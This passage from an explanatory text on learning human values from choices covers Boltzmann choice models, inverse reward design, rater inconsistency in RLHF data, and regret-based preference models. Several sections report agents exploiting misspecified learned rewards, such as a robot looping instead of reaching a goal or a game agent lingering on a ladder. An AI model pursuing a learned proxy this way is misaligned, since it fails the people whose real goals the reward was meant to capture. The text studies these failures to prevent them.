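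Politeness complicates this further. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, describe a model that cognitive scientists fitted to people giving feedback on a friend's poem or cake. In its basic form, the probability of an utterance is

P(utterance | opinion) ∝ exp(α × (φ × informativeness + (1 − φ) × kindness))

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability a literal-minded listener would assign to the speaker's true opinion after hearing the utterance. Kindness is how favorable that listener would then expect the opinion to be. The parameter φ sets the relative weight the speaker gives to each, and α plays the role of β. A fuller version adds a third motive, the speaker's wish to appear honest or kind.

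Suppose a user is equally likely to like or dislike an assistant's draft, and says either "good" or "bad". Assume that a literal-minded listener takes either word to be right 90% of the time, that α is 1, and that a listener's belief that the user liked the draft is worth 3 in kindness. A blunt user (φ = 1) calls a liked draft "good" 90% of the time and a disliked one "good" 10% of the time, so "good" means a 90% chance that they liked it. A user who weighs being informative and being kind equally (φ = 0.5) calls a liked draft "good" 91% of the time and a disliked one "good" 53% of the time. From this user, "good" raises the probability that they liked the draft only from 50% to 63%, while "bad" still means an 84% chance that they disliked it. An assistant that assumes every user is blunt will think its drafts are more popular than they are.

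### Inverse reward design

A designer who writes a reward function is also communicating, but a standard reinforcement learning system optimizes exactly what she wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the written function as evidence about the one she intended. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She thinks of lawns and dirt paths but not lava, so her reward function has no penalty for lava, and a robot that follows it may drive through lava to reach the target.

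The method assumes that Alice chose her reward function because it produced good behavior in her test environments. In the general choice formula, the choice set is every reward function she could have written, and the grounding is the behavior each would produce in those tests:

P(written | true) = exp(β × V(written, true)) / Σ exp(β × V(other, true))

Here V(written, true) is the return a robot gets under the true reward function when it follows the written one in the test environments. The sum covers every reward function Alice could have written.

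A small case shows what the robot learns. In Alice's test yard, it can cross the grass in 3 steps or go around on dirt in 5, and each step costs 1. Crossing the grass costs either 4 extra or nothing, and touching lava costs either 100 or nothing. This gives four possible true reward functions, equally likely at the start, and Alice could have written any of the four. She writes a grass penalty of 4 and no lava penalty, which sends the robot around on the dirt. At β = 1:

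| True reward function | Chance that Alice writes what she wrote | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 4, lava costs 0 | 44% | 44% |
| Grass costs 4, lava costs 100 | 44% | 44% |
| Grass costs 0, lava costs 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Grass costs 0, lava costs 100 | 6% | 6% |

The grass penalty is good evidence because without it the robot would have crossed the lawn during the test, so the robot ends up 88% sure that grass matters. The yard has no lava, so any lava penalty would have produced the same path. The missing lava penalty is therefore no evidence, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as before.

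The same reasoning applies to ordinary instructions. If someone who has only seen direct flights says "book the cheapest", the instruction is weak evidence about whether they would accept a 19-hour layover.

The robot's best action depends on the prior. Suppose crossing a strip of lava saves 4 steps. With a 50% chance that lava is harmful, the expected penalty is 50, so the robot goes around. If the prior had made that chance only 1%, the expected penalty would be 1, and a robot maximizing expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst of them. In their simulations, this kept the robot out of the lava far more reliably than following the written reward function. They acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

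In harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square of the map. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that sorted squares into grass, dirt and target. The classifier's labels aren't a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so the robot had to find a weighted sum that matched the resulting behavior and work out how uncertain to be about it.

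No human designers took part in these tests. The model also treats a designer's errors as random, but a real designer who overlooks lava once will probably overlook it every time. More test environments help only if some contain what she overlooked. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), however, designers wrote a separate reward function for each environment, and the learner combined these functions as observations of one true reward. This took designers less effort than writing a single function for all the environments, and the robots performed better.

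### Stated values and real payments

Economists can check some of what people say against what they do by comparing what people say they would pay for a thing with what people actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) pooled 28 studies that had asked for hypothetical and real payments in the same format. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to real payment was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were extreme, the largest about 25. Other reviews found somewhat more exaggeration than that median. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, reports a factor of two, and Kanya et al. (2019) found a pooled ratio of 1.79.

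People overstate what they would pay by a factor that varies, which matters to a learner because a constant factor would leave the ranking of their preferences intact. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated $7.18 predicts a real payment of $3.89, while a stated $26.55 predicts $10.24, so the factor grows with the amount. People exaggerated less when they accepted or refused a price, or picked from a list, than when they named a figure or made a bid. One possible reason is that a list reminds them of the alternatives. This somewhat supports asking people to compare options instead of rating them one at a time. However, the details depend heavily on the choice of statistical model, and Murphy and colleagues knew of no theory that explains the bias.

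All these ratios rest on the assumption that the real payment is the true value. That is reasonable for a pint of strawberries, but with a public good such as a cleaner river, people can leave the paying to others, so someone who pays little may still value it highly. Purchases also reflect temptation and habit. The person who takes cake on six days out of ten may sincerely say that they would rather eat salad, and Bob may say that he wants to stop smoking. But people also say such things to make a good impression.

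Neither statements nor purchases are automatically the better guide to values. A learner that uses both needs a separate likelihood model for each. The model of statements should account for exaggeration and self-presentation, and the model of purchases should account for temptation and free riding. A ratio of 1.35 could come from inflated statements or from payments that are too low. To tell which, the learner has to know something about the situation, such as whether the good is public or whether the person had reason to impress the interviewer.

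### Literal and pedagogic readings

People also act differently when they want somebody to learn from them. A *literal* person does what is best for the task, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that inform the learner, even when those actions aren't the most direct. The learner can assume either kind of behavior. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption does less harm when it is wrong.

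In their example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement. The robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability to one in three. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, concludes that grass is forbidden, since a pedagogic person would have taken it if it were allowed.

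Milli and Dragan proved a ranking for any situation in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, written U(person, robot). Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the robot that does best with H₀. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀ at least as well as H₀ does, and R₁ the robot that does best with H₁. The proof has three steps:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best robot for H₁.
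2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ teaches R₀ at least as well as H₀ does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best robot for H₀.

Steps 2 and 3 together show that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The literal robot's worst case is also at least as good as the pedagogic robot's, because step 3 shows that the literal robot does at least as well with a literal person.

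The better worst case doesn't make it the better choice on average. In the grass example, suppose the robot's loss is the squared difference between the probability it gives to "allowed" and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. The average losses are then:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.250 | 0 |

The losses follow the proved ranking. But if more than 60% of people teach, the pedagogic robot has the lower average loss. A developer with good evidence about how common teaching is should use that evidence.

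The proof also assumes that the robot has the right model of literal people and that teachers help a literal robot. Both assumptions may fail with real people, so Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colors was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was told that another person would watch their moves and then play a separate grid, and that this learner's points would be added to their own. These teachers tended to visit several safe colors, and some walked in loops over safe tiles to show that they were safe.

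As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people inferred the reward less accurately than the literal robot with teachers. Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with teachers, although this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot used a leading cognitive model of teaching, with parameters that earlier researchers had chosen to match these same demonstrations.

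Part of the explanation is that people asked to teach don't always do it. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody identified. Giving the robot a mixture of the two models didn't improve its inferences, even though the mixture predicted the teachers' moves far better.

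A model that predicts human behavior better doesn't necessarily infer people's values better, as Milli and Dragan show with a small constructed example. With nine observations, one model assigns the behavior four times the probability that another does. After applying Bayes' rule, however, the better predictor gives the true values a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse one.

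The experiment supports the literal reading as a default for demonstrations, but the participants taught another person, not a robot, and only eight reward functions were possible. Someone who uses an AI system every day can see what it has learned and adjust their teaching, which could bring them closer to the pedagogic model or lead them to a method of their own. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach instead of robots that make stronger assumptions about the teacher.

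### People who know they are training an AI

Most people whose behavior trains an AI never agreed to teach it, but some act differently once they know it is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023). One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants responded to offers of $1 to $6 and received a small share of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

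In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session, while 103 heard nothing about training. The first group rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less). They might have done this to get better offers from the AI later, so a second experiment included a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI again.

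This looks like teaching at the participants' own expense. A literal learner would infer a stronger dislike of low offers than people show in ordinary play, and would predict too many rejections when nobody is training anything. But the responses may be good evidence of how people want an AI to treat others. Ordinary play is therefore the better evidence for a system that will predict people's responses, while the teaching responses may be better for one that will make the offers.

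Later experiments also cast doubt on the pedagogic reading. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues had participants train an AI that would respond to offers, including the participants' own. Someone teaching for profit would accept low offers, which would earn money now and train the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. This suggests that they were following a fairness norm without working out what the AI would learn, so a robot that assumed careful teaching would misinterpret their choices.

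The change also persists after the training stops. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, invited people back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more offers. A developer therefore can't recover people's ordinary behavior just by removing the notice.

The notice often has little effect because few people read it. *Opting In?* (Treiman and colleagues, 2026) found that most participants agreed to AI training but chose not to read how it would use their data. This group behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Data collected with consent can therefore mix two kinds of behavior. A log of who opened the details would help a learner tell them apart, although people who choose to read may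 already have cared more about fairness. All these studies used a single game with small stakes, so the size of the effect in other settings is unknown.

### Ratings as survey answers

People who rate AI answers for a living often have to score things they have no opinion about, unlike the ultimatum game players, who had a view about being offered $2 out of $10. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should treat preference collection as survey design and first check whether the raters' responses measure anything. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people, asked the same question months apart, answer almost at random.

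Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of rating. Some express a real preference, and some are *non-attitudes*, which people give only because the form requires an answer. Others are *constructed* on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and a few are artifacts of the task, as when a rater misreads it. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges give people anything to have an opinion about.

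In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful requests are. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Of the ratings for equivalent requests, 17% differed by more than 30 points. This is a fairer measure than the headline figure, that 36% of paired ratings differed by 15 points or more, because more than half of the pairs involved requests that really did differ in harmfulness.

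A standard likelihood model can account for some of this inconsistency. If a rater prefers answer A in 75% of contexts, the Boltzmann formula at β = 1 gives A a reward 1.1 higher than the alternative. That estimate is sensible if the rater is weighing real considerations that vary with the context, but wrong if the 75% comes from which answer appeared first. Inconsistent raters can also differ systematically from others. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

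That doesn't show the new verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter may simply favor strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models trained on such data.

Most datasets don't allow even this much checking. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that they typically record only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, so the same labels could come from either a stable preference or a rater's passing state, such as tiredness.

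Open-ended questions don't force a choice, but they leave the choice set unclear. PRISM also asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats their short answers as what came to mind first. Someone who asks for politeness and doesn't mention honesty probably hasn't rejected honesty. As with Alice's missing lava penalty, a learner should treat the omission as weak evidence.

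Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small share of questions, sometimes in different words. This takes little extra work and would expose many non-attitudes, but it won't reveal when raters interpret a question differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will answer the repeated questions consistently.

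## Deciding what a comparison measures: outcomes or quality of decisions

Someone comparing two *segments*, short stretches of a trajectory such as three seconds of driving each, may prefer the one in which better things happened or the one with better driving. Raters can likewise interpret "helpful" in different ways. The Bradley–Terry formula compares two scores but doesn't specify what they measure. Christiano and colleagues scored each segment by its summed reward, and *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) reports that most later work makes the same assumption.

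### Three scores for a segment

*Partial return* is the reward collected during the segment. *Regret* measures how far the decisions in the segment fell short of the best ones available. *Change in expected return* measures how much better or worse off the segment left things, counting both the reward collected and the prospects at the end. With V(s) for the value of a state and Q(s, a) for the value of an action, both assuming the best possible behavior afterward, the formulas without discounting are:

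partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

regret = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

change in expected return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(end) − V(start)

Each term in the regret is how much worse one action is than the best action in that situation, so an optimal action adds nothing. Because less regret is better, the Bradley–Terry formula uses negative regret as the score.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as an alternative to partial return and illustrated the difference with two segments of driving near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall and the segment stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash has a reward of −100, and nothing else affects reward. The first car starts safe but can no longer avoid a crash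 when the segment ends. The second car's best option at the start is the scrape, which it takes.

| | Car about to crash | Car that escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Change in expected return | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

At β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that 99.3% of people prefer the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. The other two models predict that nearly everyone prefers the car that escapes.

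Regret here is exactly minus the change in expected return because the outcome of each action is certain. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is then the reward for the step plus the value of the next state, so the values of the states in between cancel when the steps are added up.

The models' predictions differ when luck is involved. Consider again the lottery ticket that wins 10 with a 1% chance and otherwise loses 1. If somebody buys it and wins, the partial return and the change in expected return are both 10, so the models based on them predict that people will almost always prefer this segment to one in which nobody buys a ticket. Buying has a regret of 0.89 whether the ticket wins or loses, so at β = 1 the regret model predicts that 71% prefer the segment without the ticket. The first prediction makes sense if people are judging the result, and the second makes sense if they are judging the decision.

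### Whether the comparisons determine the best policy

Knox and colleagues asked what a learner could recover if people followed each model exactly and compared every pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. They call a model identifiable if the learner can always use this data to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

The regret model passes this test. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the optimal segments rank highest. Together, these segments contain every optimal action in every state, which determines the optimal policies. Any reward function that fits the comparisons perfectly must produce the same ranking, and therefore the same optimal policies. The proof holds with or without noise in the answers.

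The partial-return model fails in several ways. One counterexample is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that pays −10 or +11 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better action. If the winning payoff were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average and the safe option would be better.

| | Win pays 11 | Win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Gamble | Play safe |
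| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tie, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tie |

People who judge by partial return and never make mistakes give the same answers in both cases, so the learner cannot work out whether to gamble from any number of comparisons. These people compare outcomes one at a time, which reveals the order of the payoffs but not their sizes. Change in expected return has the same weakness here.

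Noise can help, because how often people make mistakes depends on how much the options differ in value. At β = 1, people would choose the safe 0 over a win of 11 about 1.7 times in 100,000, and over a win of 9 about 12 times in 100,000. But a learner that relies on this needs an enormous amount of data and exactly the right formula for mistakes.

A similar problem can arise even when luck plays no part. Suppose a robot can leave a room directly, with a penalty of 3, or by a detour of two steps. If the penalty for each step of the detour is 1, the detour is better, and if it is 2, the direct exit is better. People who compare segments one step long prefer a step of the detour to the direct exit in both cases, because they never see the total penalty for the detour.

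### Adding a constant to every step

Another failure also affects noisy preferences. In a task where every step has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches a goal, a direct route of 2 steps has a return of −2 and a roundabout route of 6 steps has a return of −6. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes these returns to 2 and 6, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal.

If people compare equal-length segments by partial return, their answers don't change, because every two-step segment gains the same 4. A learner that fits these comparisons perfectly may infer a reward that favors either hurrying to the goal or avoiding it forever.

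The constant does no harm if all trajectories have the same length, because it adds the same amount to each. Knox and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to run for a fixed time. Developers can also include pairs in which one segment reaches the end early and the other continues. The constant then adds a different amount to each segment, which affects the predicted preference. Regret avoids the problem because it changes whenever the best action changes.

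A related difficulty is inferring the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If each segment is a single step, its partial return is just the reward for that step, so the comparisons give no evidence about the discount factor. Regret depends on the discount factor even for a single step, because V and Q depend on it.

### What people did in the delivery task

These results show what a learner could infer if people followed each model, but not which model people follow. To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, coins added $1, and roadblocks cost $1. Participants practiced the game, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After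 removing people who didn't understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

Each model's score is its average loss, a logarithmic penalty that developers also use to train reward models, so lower is better. Converting each average back into a probability makes the size of the difference clearer.

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability per answer |
|---|---|---|
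| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The more direct evidence is that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which the partial-return model can't explain. Outcomes in this game were certain, so the data can't distinguish regret from change in expected return.

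The researchers then learned reward functions from the answers and tested the resulting policies. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although regret usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 91 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often. This comparison somewhat favors partial return, because the researchers collected a second batch of pairs to help it. Without that batch, learning with partial return produced policies worse than random driving.

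Regret takes more computation, however, because the learner must recompute the value of the best behavior whenever it adjusts its estimate of the reward. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that was practical on a small grid, but doing the same for a language model is much harder.

### Evaluators who don't know the best policy

People can judge regret only if they have some idea of what the best decision would have been. Knox and colleagues made the delivery game hard to play optimally, and regret still predicted better, so people don't need perfect knowledge. But a person with a wrong belief about the task can seriously mislead a learner that assumes people judge by regret.

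*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. The evaluator wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer segments in which it heads left. A learner that assumes the evaluator knows that the grid doesn't wrap around infers that there is something valuable on the left.

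One proposal is to score a segment by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the person's own estimate of the value of the final state. The learner fits two functions, one for what the person wants and one for what they expect. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, one simulated person believed that the grid wrapped around and another didn't, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. That is a lot of data for 25 squares, even though the simulated people followed the assumed model exactly.

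With enough data, this model also works for people who judge by partial return, since the learner can set the estimated future value to zero. But a learner that assumes partial return generally infers the wrong reward from people who look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy also found that the learner needs fewer comparisons if both segments end in the same state, because the estimated future values then cancel.

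Other proposals make different assumptions about which future the evaluator has in mind. Assmus and colleagues assume that people imagine the system continuing to behave as it has, which is easier than imagining optimal behavior. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) still uses regret but also records which policy produced each segment, because assuming that an optimal policy produced every segment can mislead the learner.

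### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people look ahead, it may seem surprising that training with partial return has worked so often. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Suppose people judge by regret while the learner assumes partial return. The learner looks for a number to attach to each step so that the sums explain people's choices. The numbers that do this are minus the regret of each step, which researchers call the *optimal advantage*:

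A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The learner then uses these numbers as rewards, although they measure the quality of decisions. If the numbers are exact, this mistake does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and a policy reaches it only by always acting optimally. Training can even be faster, because a bad decision lowers the reward immediately instead of many steps later.

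In practice the advantages are estimates, and comparisons of equal-length segments can't determine what constant has been added to all of them. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, since the robot wastes that step and another to undo it. If the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, a step toward the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. A round trip then earns 1, so the robot keeps going back and forth and never reaches the goal. If they are only 0.5 too high, a round trip earns −1 and the robot goes to the goal.

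Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations to compare this mistaken use of the estimated advantages with taking the action that has the highest one. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or a negative total. They also found a partial remedy in continuing segments past the end of the task with steps that earn nothing. This moves the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

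A learner can avoid the problem by never treating the numbers as rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret model to train a policy from comparisons without learning a reward function or running reinforcement learning. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies this approach to comparisons from many people.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more dangerous version of the mistake. If people choose by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return, the learner can reward states for where they lead. Suppose a robot waits about 100 steps in a lobby before it reaches a ladder. Being on the ladder gives a reward of −1, the next step gives 100, and then the robot returns to the lobby. Repeating this cycle averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for being on the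 ladder is 5 instead of −1, because people like to see the robot get there. Under the learned reward, staying on the ladder gives 5 per step, while repeating the cycle averages about 1.03. The robot therefore stays on the ladder, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as the learned reward function giving the agent reward for progress toward the key.

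The two results are compatible. Advantage measures how much an action changes the agent's prospects, so an agent can't keep earning it by staying in a good position. It can keep earning value that way, because value measures the position itself. Which of the two a learner picks up depends partly on the form of the reward function. When outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices. In that case, a reward function that scores only states will tend to represent value, while one that scores actions in each state can represent advantage. The harm also depends on the task, and is worst when the agent can linger in a promising state but can rarely reach the real goal.

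### Why single answers hide the difference

For a chat assistant, the state is usually the conversation so far, the action is a whole answer, and each segment is one step long. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels in the difference between their regrets, leaving only the difference in Q. If the episode ends with the answer, Q is the reward for that answer. Partial return and regret then give identical probabilities, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them.

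Although conversations often continue, Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems trained the assistant to maximize the learned score one answer at a time, as if later turns didn't count. The code is the same whether people judge by partial return or by regret, but ignoring later turns needs a justification if they judge by partial return. If they judge by regret, it makes sense, because the score is an advantage that already accounts for what comes later.

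The interpretation matters once a developer adds up scores over several turns. For example, a rater may prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because the question will lead to a better answer on the next turn. If the learner treats that preference as a reward for asking questions, an assistant trained on whole conversations could keep asking them.

The same issue arises within a single answer when people judge partly finished reasoning. A reader may prefer one unfinished proof to another because it looks more likely to succeed, even though neither has solved anything yet. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trains language models with a regret-based method for such cases and reports consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets. Its claim that people judge this way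 draws on earlier psychological research. The gains support the training method but are only indirect evidence about how raters think.

### Teaching people to follow the model

A developer could also keep the likelihood model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in three ways, using the delivery game:

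- They displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it. This requires knowing the true reward, so it served only as a test of whether people can be influenced at all.
- They taught people to calculate one of the scores and use it, with practice and feedback.
- They changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage regret. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"

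The table gives the share of answers that matched a noise-free version of each model.

| Intervention | Model encouraged | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
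| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the score had a large effect, and so did training. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. In every control group, regret matched more answers than partial return did, which agrees with the 2022 data.

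The new game was about a spaceship and had different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to it, but training in regret made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and gave lower ratings of their ability to work out the score (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). The control group was already at 73%, which also left less room for improvement.

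In a further experiment with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers tried to separate regret from change in expected return by writing a different question for each. Neither question significantly moved people toward the intended model. The question written for change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead made answers fit the regret model significantly better.

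These numbers come from few people. The display experiment had about 40 participants per group, but the others had 9 or 10. The significance tests count individual answers, about 50 from each person, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment.

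Closer agreement with a model didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers often led to poor driving, probably because too few pairs included a segment that reached the destination early, which left the constant undetermined. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results. In the new game, regret training didn't make answers fit the model better, but the learned rewards still led to near-optimal behavior more often than the control group's did.

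### Does training change what people express?

A developer who teaches people how to answer may end up inferring what it taught them instead of their values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they change how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. This is nearly true by design in their experiments, because they told participants what everything was worth. But a rater judging medical advice or a political essay brings their own values, and may not be able to separate them from the instructions.

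The participants' ratings of the rules suggest that the objection is partly justified. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in regret rated their rule 6.3, while those trained in partial return rated theirs 4.2. The instructions for partial return told people not to choose a path just because the van looked likely to do better later. Many in that group therefore gave answers they partly disagreed with. A developer who looked only at the model's fit would count this as a success.

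Untrained people's answers aren't neutral either, because people may interpret "Which path do you prefer?" differently without the developer knowing. A clearer question can remove that ambiguity without telling anyone what to value. Training is easiest to defend when it explains which question is being asked and people agree that the question is sensible, and hardest to defend when it teaches a rule the developer chose to make the computation easier. Asking raters whether they agree, and keeping an untrained group for comparison, would help distinguish these cases.

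Developers can also ask more than one question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of comparisons for different models. For example, people will say that winning the lottery is better than losing it when asked about outcomes, but they may say that buying the ticket was a mistake when asked about decisions. A learner can use both kinds of answers if each is labeled with the question that was asked.

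## Setting how noisy people are assumed to be

Knowing which question a person is answering doesn't tell a learner how reliably they answer it. The canteen example simply set β to 1. With the same record of six cake days and four salad days, other values lead to very different degrees of confidence:

| β | Chance of cake each day if it is worth 1 more | Posterior for "values cake more" |
|---|---|---|
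| 0.2 | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% |

Cake's two-day lead multiplies the odds by exp(2β), which is 1.5, 7.4 or 22,000 for the three values of β. The assistant orders cake in all three cases, but it has good reason to ask first when the probability is 60% and no reason to when it is 99.995%.

The record is also evidence about β. Someone who values cake more by 1 would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of producing these ten days at β = 5, compared with roughly one in a thousand at the two lower values. A learner that starts with all three values of β equally likely ends up 69% sure that the person values cake more. A very low fitted β can also be a sign that the model omits something, such as temptation.

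### Where the exponential form comes from

In the maximum-entropy argument of Jeon and colleagues, the probabilities p(c) maximize the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), for a given average shortfall ε, and add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−ln p(c) − 1 + λ + β × r(c) = 0, so p(c) ∝ exp(β × r(c))

Here λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is set to produce the shortfall ε. If cake is worth 1 more than salad, someone who picks salad four days in ten has an average shortfall of 0.4, which corresponds to β = 0.41. Choosing at random gives a shortfall of 0.5 and β = 0. A larger shortfall makes β negative, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

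This argument sets β for one choice set at a time. Suppose a person's average shortfall is 0.1 in every choice set. When two options differ by 1, the person picks the worse one 10% of the time, so β is 2.2. When they differ by 10, the person picks the worse one 1% of the time, so β is 0.46. Using a single β for every choice is an extra assumption that the argument doesn't justify.

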